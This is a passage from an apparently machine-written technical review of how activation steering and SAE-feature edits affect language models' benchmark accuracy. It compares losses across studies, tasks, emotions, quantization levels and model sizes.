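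The condition that combined prompting and steering gives better evidence on whether the style itself lowers accuracy. On the 8B model, it produced the strongest style and scored 6.6 points higher on MMLU than steering alone. If the style caused the accuracy loss, a stronger style should have lowered the score further. Adding the prompt raised accuracy from 24.7% to 50.9% for the educational request and from 33.3% to 50.6% for the emotional request.

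The prompt may have helped by making the edits smaller. A prompt asking for emotion probably raises the natural strength of emotional features, so reaching the same target would take a smaller push. This explanation depends on Auto Steer working like a clamp, and the study did not test it.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* also supports the conclusion. It steered the same 70B model towards compassion, which is close to the emotional and empathetic styles, and the model lost between 0.1 and about 7 points on MMLU depending on the steering rule. Steering towards a warm tone evidently doesn't have to lower MMLU scores by 12 points. However, the two studies scored MMLU differently, and the compassion study chose its steering strength with a coherence check, while Sprejer and colleagues used the vendor's default.

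*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar gap in text quality across 50 behaviours. Steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted replies. They averaged 44.0 for relevance to the topic, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting baselines. The comparison is fairer in one respect, because steering matched or beat prompting at producing personality traits. Steering did much worse than prompting at imitating public figures, which requires knowledge about them.

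The choice of style still matters. Auto Steer applied the same procedure to every request, but accuracy ranged from 24.7% to 61.4%. The loss seems to depend on which features and strengths the tool selects for each request. A developer can't assume that a steering tool that works well for "concise" will also work well for "humorous".

Sprejer and colleagues expect the result to extend from Auto Steer to similar feature-based methods, but they warn against generalising from a single method. Accuracy fell along with coherence in both models. Replies with the lowest coherence grade were right 30 to 35% of the time, compared with 70 to 90% for replies with the highest grade. A developer who sees a steered model's writing become confused can therefore expect its answers to get worse too.

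### Sentiment steering on arithmetic problems

Gentler steering for sentiment has caused much smaller losses. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, measured its effect on GSM8K in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They mainly wanted to know whether steering causes larger losses in quantized models, which store their weights in fewer bits to save memory. They tested each model in its usual 16-bit form and in 8-bit and 4-bit versions.

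They built each vector from the activation difference between positive and negative texts, added it at one middle layer, and used a separate classifier to judge the sentiment of what the model wrote. They also swept the coefficient. Because the same coefficient can have different effects in different models, they compared losses at the same amount of sentiment change:

loss at matched effect = GSM8K score at α = 0 − GSM8K score at α*

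Here α* is the coefficient at which the sentiment change reaches a chosen share of the largest change in the sweep, usually half. Suppose the sentiment score is 20 without steering and 80 at its highest. Half of the 60-point change is 30 points, so α* is the coefficient at which the score reaches 50. If GSM8K accuracy is 88% without steering and 85% at that coefficient, the loss is 3 percentage points.

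In the 16-bit models, the loss at matched effect averaged 2 to 5 points, which is small compared with the Auto Steer losses, especially on a test with long written solutions.

The selection rule makes the average loss of 2 to 5 points look slightly better than it should. Bhandari and Wade first tried half of the largest sentiment change and accepted it only if the 16-bit loss was below 10 points. Otherwise they tried 40%, then 30%. Most runs passed at half, but a minority of the Llama and Mistral runs passed only at a lower level, so they must have lost at least 10 points at half. The average therefore describes mild to moderate sentiment steering in runs where the loss was already known to be limited.

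An error in the scoring program also affected the first results. The program missed some correct answers, and fixing it changed the scores of 1,644 replies. One Llama run that had appeared to lose too much accuracy at every level passed after the correction, so its arithmetic ability had not fallen as much as the first results suggested.

Quantization made little difference to the benchmark losses from steering. On average, the 8-bit models lost 1.0 point less than the 16-bit models, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.6 points less to 0.7 points more. The 4-bit models lost 1.7 points less, but their interval, from 6.7 points less to 3.3 points more, is too wide to rule out a real difference. The steering vectors were also nearly the same in the quantized models, with a cosine similarity to the 16-bit vectors of at least 0.989 in 8 bits and 0.945 in 4 bits.

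In the sentiment tests, quantization to 4 bits cut Mistral's unsteered GSM8K accuracy from 54.4% to 35.1%, a far larger loss than steering caused. Steering then appeared to lower accuracy by 8 points less in the 4-bit version than in the 16-bit one. Bhandari and Wade partly attribute this to the low starting score, which leaves less to lose. But the 16-bit loss was at most 5 points, so a loss 8 points smaller would mean that steering improved the 4-bit model's score, which a low starting score can't explain. Chance variation or some interaction with the rounding errors might be responsible.

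Bhandari and Wade began with MMLU as their main test and later dropped it. They add the steering vector only at the most recent token, so a question scored on one answer letter is steered just once, and MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every coefficient they tried. When they steered all the tokens as a check, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. Flat MMLU accuracy under last-token steering is therefore weak evidence that a style vector is harmless in normal use.

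### Longer and shorter answers

The same study steered the length of the model's reasoning, which a developer might want to control to save computing time. Bhandari and Wade built the vectors from verbose and terse answers to the same prompts and tested Gemma 2 9B as well as the three other models.

Steering for longer replies lengthened them gradually at first. Qwen's median reply grew from 203 to 258 tokens as the coefficient rose from 0 to 40. Beyond a certain strength, replies ran on towards the 2,048-token limit, and then the model stopped finishing them. Steering for shorter replies hardly worked. Replies became at most 12 to 30% shorter, depending on the model, before the model suddenly began returning empty answers.

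The next table shows the range of coefficients over which almost all replies ended normally, and the relative strength at each end of that range for vectors of length one.

| Model | Safe coefficients | Length of residual stream | Relative strength at the limits | Most shortening before collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −40 to 40 | 267 | 0.15 | about 15% |
| Mistral 7B | −4 to 4 | 10.4 | 0.38 | about 27% |
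| Gemma 2 9B | −200 to 200 | 403 | 0.50 | about 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6 to 8 | 9.4 | 0.64 to 0.85 | about 30% |

The safe coefficients for Mistral and Gemma differ by a factor of 50, but the corresponding relative strengths are close. Across all four models, the limits on relative strength differ by a factor of about four to six. Using relative strength therefore removes most of the difference between models, but a developer still can't copy a setting from one model to another.

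Steering toward longer replies reduces arithmetic accuracy only slightly within the safe range. At matched effect, the 16-bit models' average GSM8K loss was 0.6 points for Qwen and between 2.1 and 2.3 for the other three. These figures are rough because Bhandari and Wade had to interpolate some of the values from GSM8K scores measured at other coefficients. Llama was also unstable, and its 8-bit version lost 23 points on average, with very large differences between runs.

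They also found that the matched-effect method can fail badly near a collapse. Their original rule recorded a length of zero when every reply failed to finish. In three of the four models it treated this zero as the largest steering effect, so the chosen coefficient fell at the edge of the collapse. The average measured loss was 53 points where many nearby replies had failed and 8 points where almost none had. Leaving out coefficients at which more than 10% of replies failed fixed most of the problem. Comparisons of steering methods at equal effect would need a similar check for behaviours that can drop to zero.

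These results may also help explain why the concise request lowered benchmark scores so little with Auto Steer. If replies barely shorten until the model collapses, a default setting below that point might change their length only slightly. This is a guess, because Sprejer and colleagues graded the style of the steered replies but did not report their length.

### Sentiment against spam

Two vectors built with the same procedure can have different effects on MMLU scores. *Deep Noir* (Bobe, Vetaw et al., 2026) describes a program that chooses the steering settings automatically. The program reads the model's provisional answer at each layer to find where that answer settles, picks up to four attention heads there, and searches for the best steering strength on a few dozen labelled examples. It then adds the vector only to the part of the residual stream that it assigns to those heads.

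The program steers a model to more accurately classify film reviews as positive or negative and messages as spam or not spam. The sentiment vector corrects the model's judgement of the reviewer's sentiment rather than making the model write more cheerfully, which is a different use from the one in the quantization study.

Steering improved sentiment accuracy by an average of 13.1 points and spam accuracy by 16.7 points in three models with about 1 billion parameters. To check for side effects, Bobe and colleagues tested the steered models on 200 MMLU questions from four subjects. Sentiment steering changed the MMLU score by at most 4 points in any model. Spam steering lowered it by 9.5 points in Llama, 2.5 in Gemma and 10 in the larger Mistral 7B, but raised it by 8.5 in OLMo.

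They conclude that sentiment steering is well contained and that the loss depends on how close the steered concept is to the subject being tested. But the small models scored only 22 to 29% on MMLU without steering, about what guessing would give (25%), so they had almost no measurable knowledge to lose. A 9.5-point drop would put the small Llama model between 12.5% and 19.5%. Losing knowledge can't push a score below the guessing rate on its own, so the drop probably came from the vector making the model favour certain answer letters, or from random variation. OLMo's 8.5-point gain from steering with a spam detector is likewise unlikely to reflect added knowledge.

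Sampling error is also large. A score of 25% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 4-point change under sentiment steering could be noise.

Mistral's 10-point loss is more interesting because it comes from a larger model. However, steering improved Mistral's spam classification by 22 points and its sentiment classification by only 4, since the model already classified sentiment correctly 87.6% of the time. The spam edit may simply have been stronger. A fairer test would compare the two vectors at the same relative strength or the same gain in accuracy.

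It is also unclear in what sense spam is closer than film reviews to exam subjects. Bobe and colleagues proposed distance as an explanation after seeing their results, and they did not measure it separately. Their results are compatible with steering sentiment causing only small benchmark losses, but they add little to the stronger evidence from GSM8K.

### Anger, evangelism and conspiracy

Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, tested several concepts that change both tone and content. Their method compares SAE features on texts that do and do not show a concept. It discards features that fire too often or respond mainly to the start of a text, keeps the strongest few, and calculates a vector that should switch them on with few side effects.

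They compared this vector with CAA and two simpler SAE methods on Gemma 2 2B. Each vector had length one and was added at every token at layer 12. They tested on the first five questions from each MMLU subject (285 in all) and the first ten from each MMLU-Pro category. For each method, they averaged the scores over vectors for anger, Christian evangelism and belief in conspiracies.

All four methods produced nearly the same results. Scores stayed close to the unsteered baseline at coefficients below 50, fell sharply between 50 and 150, and approached zero above that, where the model no longer gave usable answers. The published results average the three concepts, so they don't show whether anger lowered scores more than the other two.

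MMLU-Pro scores rose slightly at low coefficients for CAA and the two simpler SAE methods. Soo and colleagues suggest that a weak vector might act like a small amount of helpful noise. Chance is a simpler explanation, since the test used few questions and the gains were small.

Keeping the coefficient below 50 can rule out the most effective steering. The researchers graded short steered texts for behaviour and coherence and multiplied the two scores to find the best setting. For a vector that makes Gemma 2 2B write about love, the best coefficient was 80, which is in the range where benchmark scores were already falling for the other three concepts. A developer who tuned the steering by reading 33-token samples could therefore choose a setting that lowers the model's benchmark scores.

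The new method did produce better text, with a combined score for behaviour and coherence that averaged 0.47 across nine concepts on this model, compared with 0.22 for CAA. A better vector might reach the same effect at a lower coefficient, with a smaller benchmark loss, but the benchmark test can't confirm this because it compared the methods at equal coefficients.

### Differences between emotions

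Some emotions may do more harm than others, even under one method. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) moved a model's activations along a single line between joy and anger. Three blinded raters agreed that the emotional tone changed as intended. The text stayed fluent under steering towards joy but broke down into garbled profanity under steering towards anger. Moving the activations towards neutral first made the words better formed, but raters still found the text incoherent.

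Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026) added vectors for eight emotions to three models and report in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* that this largely preserved fluency, coherence and meaning. With their strongest setting, the average intensity of the target emotion in Qwen2.5 7B rose from 69.5 to 84.2 out of 100, and anger rose from 65.1 to 83.4.

Yong and colleagues steered the last layer, where emotions were easiest to tell apart, and that placement may have helped. A vector added after the last layer can't disturb later computation on the same token. It mainly makes some words more likely than others, so any damage has to spread through the words the model has already written. Steering this late might also protect the model's knowledge, although a cheerful choice of words could still cause errors in a written solution.

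Steering strength affects how people judge texts as well as how models score on benchmarks. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people rated texts steered towards different emotions, and steering strength had a larger effect on how comprehensible they found the texts than the choice of emotion did.

Steering can also make a model better at recognising emotions. In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) found about 251 emotion-related SAE features in each of seven models and trained a multiplier for each one. The average recognition score, which accounts for both missed emotions and false alarms, rose from 0.60 to 0.70. Most multipliers stayed close to 1, so most edits were small.

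Steering with the trained multipliers barely changed the models' ability to predict ordinary text, but a standard emotion vector sometimes did more damage. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, perplexity was 34.3 without steering, 32.9 with the trained multipliers and 61.5 with the standard vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, all three figures were about 11.5.

Cruder edits to the same features had uneven effects. When Shu and colleagues amplified the disgust features by a constant factor, the models recognised disgust better and most other emotions as well as before. Amplifying the surprise features worsened recognition of nearly every emotion. These features are often weakly active in texts about other emotions, so a large multiplier made the models detect surprise in texts that didn't express it.

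## Which tasks lose most: knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code

A steered model can keep its MMLU score and still get worse at other tasks. When researchers subtracted a self-awareness vector from Qwen2.5 14B, for example, its MMLU score rose by 0.1 points but its TriviaQA score fell by 9.5. Comparisons within single studies suggest that steering usually lowers scores more on arithmetic and free recall than on multiple-choice knowledge, and less on instruction following. Few researchers have measured how steering affects programming.

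### Four benchmarks under the same steering

Losses from different studies are a poor guide to which task is most fragile, because the studies also differ in model, vector and steering strength. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, ran four benchmarks on the same steered models. Their main aim was to stop steering vectors from making models easier to jailbreak, and they tested general ability with both ordinary vectors and vectors corrected for this problem. The results below are for the ordinary vectors.

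Li and Kasneci used three CAA vectors, for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. They added each vector to every token at a single layer, with a coefficient of +1 or −1. The table gives the unsteered scores in per cent and the average change across the three vectors in percentage points.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
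| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 65.0 | 81.9 | 84.7 | 67.5 |
| Vectors added | −1.6 | −6.1 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Vectors subtracted | −4.3 | −4.0 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unsteered | 73.0 | 86.4 | 81.2 | 57.2 |
| Vectors added | −0.2 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| Vectors subtracted | −1.4 | −3.0 | +0.5 | −4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, unsteered | 77.9 | 90.3 | 86.6 | 62.5 |
| Vectors added | −0.5 | −0.7 | −1.7 | +1.1 |
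| Vectors subtracted | +0.2 | −2.6 | −1.1 | −6.9 |

The −2.4 figure for Llama on TriviaQA covers only the corrigibility and self-awareness vectors. Across all settings, the average loss was 2.8 points on GSM8K, 2.1 on TriviaQA, 1.3 on MMLU and 0.9 on IFEval.

MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, but steering affected their scores differently, most clearly in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Subtracting any of the three vectors raised its MMLU score by 0.1 to 0.3 points and lowered its TriviaQA score by 3.7 to 9.5. The answer format may explain this. Suppose a model gives the right name a probability of 0.40 and a wrong name 0.30, and steering swaps the two probabilities. The model now writes the wrong name on TriviaQA, but on a four-option question it still picks the right name unless the wrong one is among the options. Steering may also have changed how the model words its replies,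 so that the scoring program no longer found an accepted answer. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The sign of the coefficient also affects which tasks lose more. On Llama, adding the vectors lowered GSM8K scores by nearly four times as many points as MMLU scores, while subtracting them lowered MMLU scores slightly more. On both Qwen models, adding the vectors barely lowered TriviaQA scores, but subtracting them lowered TriviaQA scores more than those on any other test.

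Part of the gap between the GSM8K and MMLU losses comes from guessing, which makes losses on multiple-choice tests look smaller. As a share of the score above chance, average losses under mild CAA steering were about 3% on each of MMLU, GSM8K and TriviaQA, and 1% on IFEval. Li and Kasneci give no confidence intervals for these scores, so small differences between tasks may be noise.

### Long answers and accumulating errors

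The usual explanation for large arithmetic losses is the length of the answer. Steering acts on every token of a worked solution, and each token becomes part of the text the model reads next, so an early slip can spoil the rest. If a solution has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

score = pⁿ

and the share of per-step reliability that steering removes is

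per-step loss = 1 − (steered score / unsteered score)^(1/n)

This allows a rough test. If most of the damage comes from errors adding up across steps, the per-step loss on GSM8K should be about as large as the share of the MMLU margin that the same steering removes. The table compares the two for Llama 3.1 8B, assuming five steps per problem. It includes Li and Kasneci's averages and the results for the refusal features that O'Brien and colleagues clamped.

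| Steering | GSM8K score | Implied per-step loss | MMLU margin over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA vectors added | 81.9 → 75.8 | 1.5% | 4% |
| CAA vectors subtracted | 81.9 → 77.9 | 1.0% | 11% |
| Feature 28305 at 2.0 | 78.9 → 76.6 | 0.6% | 11% |
| Feature 28305 at 2.5 | 78.9 → 60.7 | 5% | 21% |
| Feature 22992 at 2.5 | 78.9 → 38.9 | 13% | 14% |
| Feature 28305 at 3.0 | 78.9 → 7.1 | 38% | 35% |

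The two columns agree for the two settings that damaged arithmetic most. In the other settings, steering harmed a single arithmetic step much less than it harmed the model's exam knowledge. This would explain why mild refusal steering can lower MMLU without affecting GSM8K. It would also explain why GSM8K then collapses so quickly, because once steering starts to harm individual steps, the harm compounds over five of them. The figures depend on the assumed number of steps, and real models sometimes correct their mistakes, so the agreement in the last two rows could partly be luck.

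Other results support the account. Raj's steered models lost about 10 points on GSM8K at settings chosen to limit multiple-choice losses to 3 points. When Zhang and colleagues steered only the last token of the prompt, MMLU scores hardly changed, but GSM8K scores still fell by up to 9.6 points. MMLU scores also hardly changed in Bhandari and Wade's sentiment study when the vector acted on one token.

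However, length alone predicts some results poorly. IFEval replies are often much longer than TriviaQA answers, yet IFEval lost the least in Li and Kasneci's comparison. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* also describes MMLU as the most steering-sensitive of its three capability benchmarks, although the other two, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, grade free-form replies. That comparison is uneven, because a judge grading a whole reply may not penalize one wrong fact, while a multiple-choice test gives no partial credit.

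The number of places where one wrong token ruins the answer may better predict a task's loss. A GSM8K solution has many, since the model must copy every number correctly and use it in the right sum. An IFEval reply has few, because the checking program tests only whether the reply follows the instruction, not whether its content is true. None of the studies described here tests this directly by scoring the same questions, under the same vector, both by answer letter and by written solution.

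### Twenty-three methods on the same tests

SteerScope, a test suite by Yang and colleagues, runs short and long tests on the same steered models. It covers a much wider range of methods, 23 in all, including two kinds of prompting and two of fine-tuning, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Each method tries to make the model bring a concept from a public list of SAE features into its replies to ordinary instructions, and GPT-4o-mini rates the result from 0 to 2.

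Yang and colleagues measure eleven side effects, including changes in bias, refusals and fluency. Four of them are the capability tests below.

| Test | Concepts | Questions per concept | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 500 | 20 | Most probable answer option |
| SuperGLUE (eight language-understanding tasks) | 50 | 160 | Most probable answer option |
| MATH, easiest level only | 50 | 20 | Exact answer after up to 1,024 tokens |
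| IFEval | 50 | 20 | Checking program after up to 1,024 tokens |

They divide each loss by the range of its scale and take the average:

composite side effect = (1/11) Σ (unsteered score − steered score) / range

Yang and colleagues reverse the sign for measures where a lower score is better, such as bias. A composite of 0.10 means the eleven measures got worse by an average of 10% of their ranges. They ran most of the steering methods at 14 strengths, which let them plot a curve of side effects against success for each of those methods.

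No activation steering method beat the better of the two prompting methods on this trade-off, in which another language model writes a short instruction for each concept. A-PSR, the steering method with the highest combined quality score, learns edits at every layer and adjusts their strength for each token. It raised the concept rating by 1.30 points on the 9-billion-parameter model, with a composite side effect of 0.12.

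Simpler steering methods did worse. The table shows results for the 9-billion-parameter model on 50 concepts, with each method at the strength that gave it the best overall quality score. Relevance, also rated from 0 to 2, is how well a reply addresses the instruction. DiffMean adds the difference between two average activations, much as CAA does, and HyperSteer uses a separate network to produce a vector from a written description.

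| Method | Gain in concept rating, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Single SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Prompting had more than twice DiffMean's effect and lost about a tenth as much relevance. The last column averages results in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. DiffMean's effect on the concept carried over to these languages, but the damage nearly doubled. An English benchmark could therefore understate the harm to users who write in other languages.

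No method beat prompting on both counts, and changing the weights of the eleven measures rarely changes this result. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and the result held in more than 99.8% of them for each model. When they favoured weights that concentrate on a few measures, it held in 89% of sets for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

Some steering methods beat prompting on individual capability tests, which Yang and colleagues plot separately. A method's rank on one measure was also an unreliable guide to its rank on another, especially in the 2-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues suspect that the smaller model fails many of the questions even without steering, which would hide some of the damage steering does.

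The choice of target probably favours prompting too, because it is easy to ask a model to mention a topic. Traits that are harder to request, such as resistance to jailbreaks, might give a different result. Sampling may also affect the long tests, because Yang and colleagues generated every reply at a temperature of 1.0, at which the model often picks less likely tokens. A vector that makes wrong tokens slightly more probable would then harm a MATH solution more than if the model always chose the most likely token.

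### Steering that raises scores

Some weak interventions in SteerScope improved scores on tests unrelated to the steered concept. Soo and colleagues had suggested that a weak vector might act as helpful noise, in which case its direction should hardly matter. Yang and colleagues tested this on MMLU with the 2-billion-parameter model by reversing the sign of the coefficient, and the gains from some vectors vanished or became losses.

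They conclude that the concept in the vector interacts with the ability the test measures. The pattern would fit equally well if the vector simply made the model less likely to choose an answer letter that it favours too much when unsteered, and the reversed vector made it more likely to choose that letter.

Li and Kasneci's TriviaQA results for the larger Qwen also depend on the sign. Adding the vectors raises the score by an average of 1.1 points, and subtracting them lowers it by 6.9. Letter preferences can't be the cause, because TriviaQA has no answer letters.

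*The Assistant Axis* (2026) also found that some settings of activation capping slightly raised some benchmark scores. Capping limits how far a model's activations can move along a direction linked to its default assistant persona. The researchers applied it at every token and tested Qwen and Llama models on 541 IFEval prompts, 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, 1,000 GSM8K problems and 171 questions from EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. The setting they chose cut successful jailbreaks by 60% while largely preserving the scores.

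They found that setting by adding up the losses on the four benchmarks and comparing the total with the reduction in harmful replies. In a sum, a gain on one test can mask a loss on another. Raj avoids this problem by checking each benchmark separately.

### Facts, logic and written work

Some steering is meant to suppress part of what a model knows. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) tried to make models judge arguments by their logical form. Models often reject a valid argument because its conclusion is false. In one of their examples, all things with fins live in the desert and dolphins have fins, so dolphins live in the desert. The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises.

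Maraia and colleagues paired each such argument with a version that replaces the content words with symbols, as in "All X need Y". For five or six middle layers, they trained a small network to predict the activation of the abstract version from that of the original. The model reads each question twice. On the first reading, the networks use the last token's activation to predict the abstract one, â. On the second, the method blends â into each token's activation a:

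a′ = (1 − α_t)a + α_t â

The weight α_t rises steadily from zero at the start of the argument to its maximum, α, at the last token. A maximum of 0.5 directly removes half of the last token's original activation, whereas ordinary vector addition shrinks the original content only through the model's own rescaling.

The steering worked very well on the arguments themselves. Maraia and colleagues measure success by accuracy reduced by the gap between believable and unbelievable cases:

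bias-penalised accuracy = accuracy × (1 − gap)

A model that is right on 95% of the arguments where logic and belief agree and 65% of those where they conflict has an accuracy of 80%, a gap of 30 points and a score of 56%. In English, steering raised the average score of six models from 58.1% to 97.0%, and fine-tuning reached 95.9%. Prompting the models to reason step by step and ignore whether the statements were realistic reached 72.0%, so prompting doesn't always beat steering. However, the steering networks learned from labelled arguments of the same kind as those in the test, which the prompt did not use.

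Maraia and colleagues looked for side effects with a multilingual version of MMLU. They split its subjects into a factual group, which included geography, biology and world history, and a reasoning group, which consisted of abstract algebra and formal logic. Their plots show that accuracy fell sharply on the factual subjects as steering strength rose, while accuracy on formal logic often fell less. At the strengths they chose for use, between 0.4 and 0.6, the models' perplexity on ordinary text rose by at most about 5%, but perplexity doesn't show which subjects lose accuracy.

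Maraia and colleagues attribute the difference to the method's purpose, since it suppresses meaning and a geography question is nearly all meaning. That is plausible, but there are two other possible explanations. The networks trained only on logical arguments, so their predictions may be worse for questions that don't resemble those arguments, and formal logic is the subject closest to the training data. The models may also have scored lower in algebra and logic before steering, so those scores had less room to fall. Comparing losses as shares of the original margin over guessing would test the second possibility. Whichever explanation is right, an average MMLU score would understate the harm to a user who asks mostly factual questions.

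Steering sometimes affects open-ended writing more than tasks that test knowledge. *Persona Matters* (2026) steered models with persona vectors while they wrote or marked short answers to school questions. Steering changed the quality of the content as well as its style, and the effects varied widely between tasks. Open-ended language-arts questions were more sensitive than science questions. When the researchers steered the model doing the marking, its marks varied 2.5 to 3 times as much on language arts as on science. They suggest that a science marking scheme leaves less room for a persona to influence the result. A multiple-choice benchmark leaves even less room, so it would miss most of these effects.

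### Code

Code should be vulnerable if steering causes errors that accumulate over an answer, because one wrong token can make a whole function fail its tests. None of the studies described in the earlier sections ran a coding benchmark such as HumanEval, MBPP (short Python exercises) or LiveCodeBench (contest problems) on a model steered towards refusal, honesty or a persona trait. The few coding results come from steering meant to improve the code itself.

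*Failure by Interference* (2025) reports HumanEval scores before and after steering. To get models to close brackets correctly, the researchers identified the attention heads that did this reliably and multiplied the output of the best 20 by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0. The table converts the published percentages into tasks solved out of 164.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Change in tasks solved |
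|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 30.48% | 29.87% | 50 to 49 |
| Llama 2 7B | 11.58% | 17.07% | 19 to 28 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 10.36% | 10.97% | 17 to 18 |

Two of the three changes amount to a single task. Llama 2's gain of nine tasks may be real, since correcting brackets would make some broken programs run. When the researchers amplified up to 60 heads, CodeLlama and Pythia lost 1 to 1.5 points, or about two tasks. These models are from 2023 and solved at most a third of the tasks without steering. The edit was also small and aimed at a coding skill, so the results are weak evidence of how a sycophancy vector would affect a modern coding model.

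*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) gives a stronger hint of damage. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B with a vector for code security at coefficients from −3 to 3, and measured the share of tasks the model solved on its first attempt, the share it solved with secure code, and a separate security score. Large coefficients, positive or negative, lowered both shares, while the security score rose. The researchers compare this to the idea that "the most secure code is the one that does nothing." A developer who tracked only the security score would have seen an improvement and missed the loss of working programs.

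*Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) describes a way to measure this kind of trade-off. It steers with three vectors for different aspects of code readability, each with its own coefficient. For each question, the researchers add up the probabilities the model gives to the good answers, with and without steering. They do this separately for readability and correctness, which puts both effects on the same scale. Like average-probability scores on multiple-choice tests, this method can detect a small shift before any program fails, but measuring how many programs still work requires running the code.

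## Model size

Larger models may lose less from steering, but the evidence is weak. Sprejer and colleagues found that Auto Steer lowered MMLU by 17.8 points on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and by 12.1 on a 70-billion-parameter one. But one honesty method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's score by 16 points. Studies that steered models of several sizes in the same way mostly report small losses at every size, in some cases because the steering barely changed the larger models.

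### Five models at the same coefficient

*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) steered Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Its main aim was to find a low-compute way of choosing which layers to steer. For each layer, the method treats the activation difference from every training pair as a point in space and measures the length of the shortest network that joins all the points. It then steers the layers with the longest networks.

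The vectors for six persona traits were each built from about 700 pairs and added at their natural length, with a coefficient of 1. MMLU was run only with the conscientiousness vector. The table's last column gives the average change in the probability of the desired answer across all six traits, and the other changes are in MMLU points.

| Model | Unsteered MMLU | One layer steered | Two layers | Three layers | Change in traits, three layers |
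|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 59.6% | +0.4 | −0.7 | −3.1 | +13.8 |
| Llama 8B | 67.9% | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.3 | +8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67.2% | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4% | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83.9% | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | +1.0 |

Only the smaller of the two Llamas lost more than two points, and only with three layers steered. The two Llamas' results fit the claim that larger models lose less, but the evidence is weak. Nearly all the scores are consistent with a test of 1,140 questions, and on a test that size the two Llamas' losses would differ by about 20 questions. Steering also shifted the smaller Llama's traits further, which may be why it lost more.

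The larger Qwen models lost almost nothing on the benchmarks, but steering also hardly changed their traits. The 32-billion-parameter model gave the conscientious answer 95.6% of the time without steering and 94.7% with three layers steered. A high starting score can't fully explain the small change. On a trait concerning religion, steering moved the same model from 60.8% to only 61.6%, while it moved the 3-billion-parameter Llama from 55.7% to 85.9%.

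The largest model's MMLU score also did not reflect a change in its writing. With three layers steered towards conscientiousness, the perplexity of its text rose from 3.5 to 10.0. Perplexity rose from 5.1 to 9.7 in the smallest Qwen and barely changed in either Llama. In the persona tests, Nguyen and colleagues added the vector only at the last token. If they did the same on MMLU, that would explain how longer text could get worse without a similar drop in the score.

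### Six models and three traits

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested six models on MMLU and TriviaQA while steering them with CAA vectors for myopia, opposition to LGBTQ rights and self-awareness. They applied each vector at coefficients of −1.5 and +1.5, giving six steered scores per model on each test. They describe performance as virtually unchanged, with the largest changes typically below 5%. The table shows the range of the steered scores, in per cent.

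| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, steered | TriviaQA, unsteered | TriviaQA, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6 | 66.5 to 67.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 33.7 | 32.6 to 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6 | 51.1 to 56.0 | 47.0 | 43.3 to 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1 | 42.9 to 58.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2 | 75.0 to 78.4 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 81.1 to 81.4 | 64.2 | 64.2 |

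Two of the three mid-sized models break the pattern. Llama 2 7B lost MMLU points in all six settings, from 3.6 when the researchers subtracted the myopia vector to 8.5 when they subtracted the self-awareness vector. Adding or subtracting the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered its score by more than 7 points. Qwen2.5 7B gained 12 points in two settings and lost 3 in another.

The gains are hard to believe. Without steering, Qwen2.5 7B scored at least 70% on MMLU in three other studies but only 46.1% here, which suggests a problem with the test set-up. Steering may have partly corrected that problem, for example by changing which answer letters the model favoured. Gemma scored 22.0% in every setting, which is below the guessing rate, so its results can't be used to measure a loss.

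The TriviaQA results are also suspicious because all 24 steered scores for the Qwen models match the unsteered scores to the decimal. Steering normally changes at least a few answers, and Li and Kasneci found losses of up to 9.5 points on TriviaQA in Qwen2.5 14B. The vectors may not have been active during this test.

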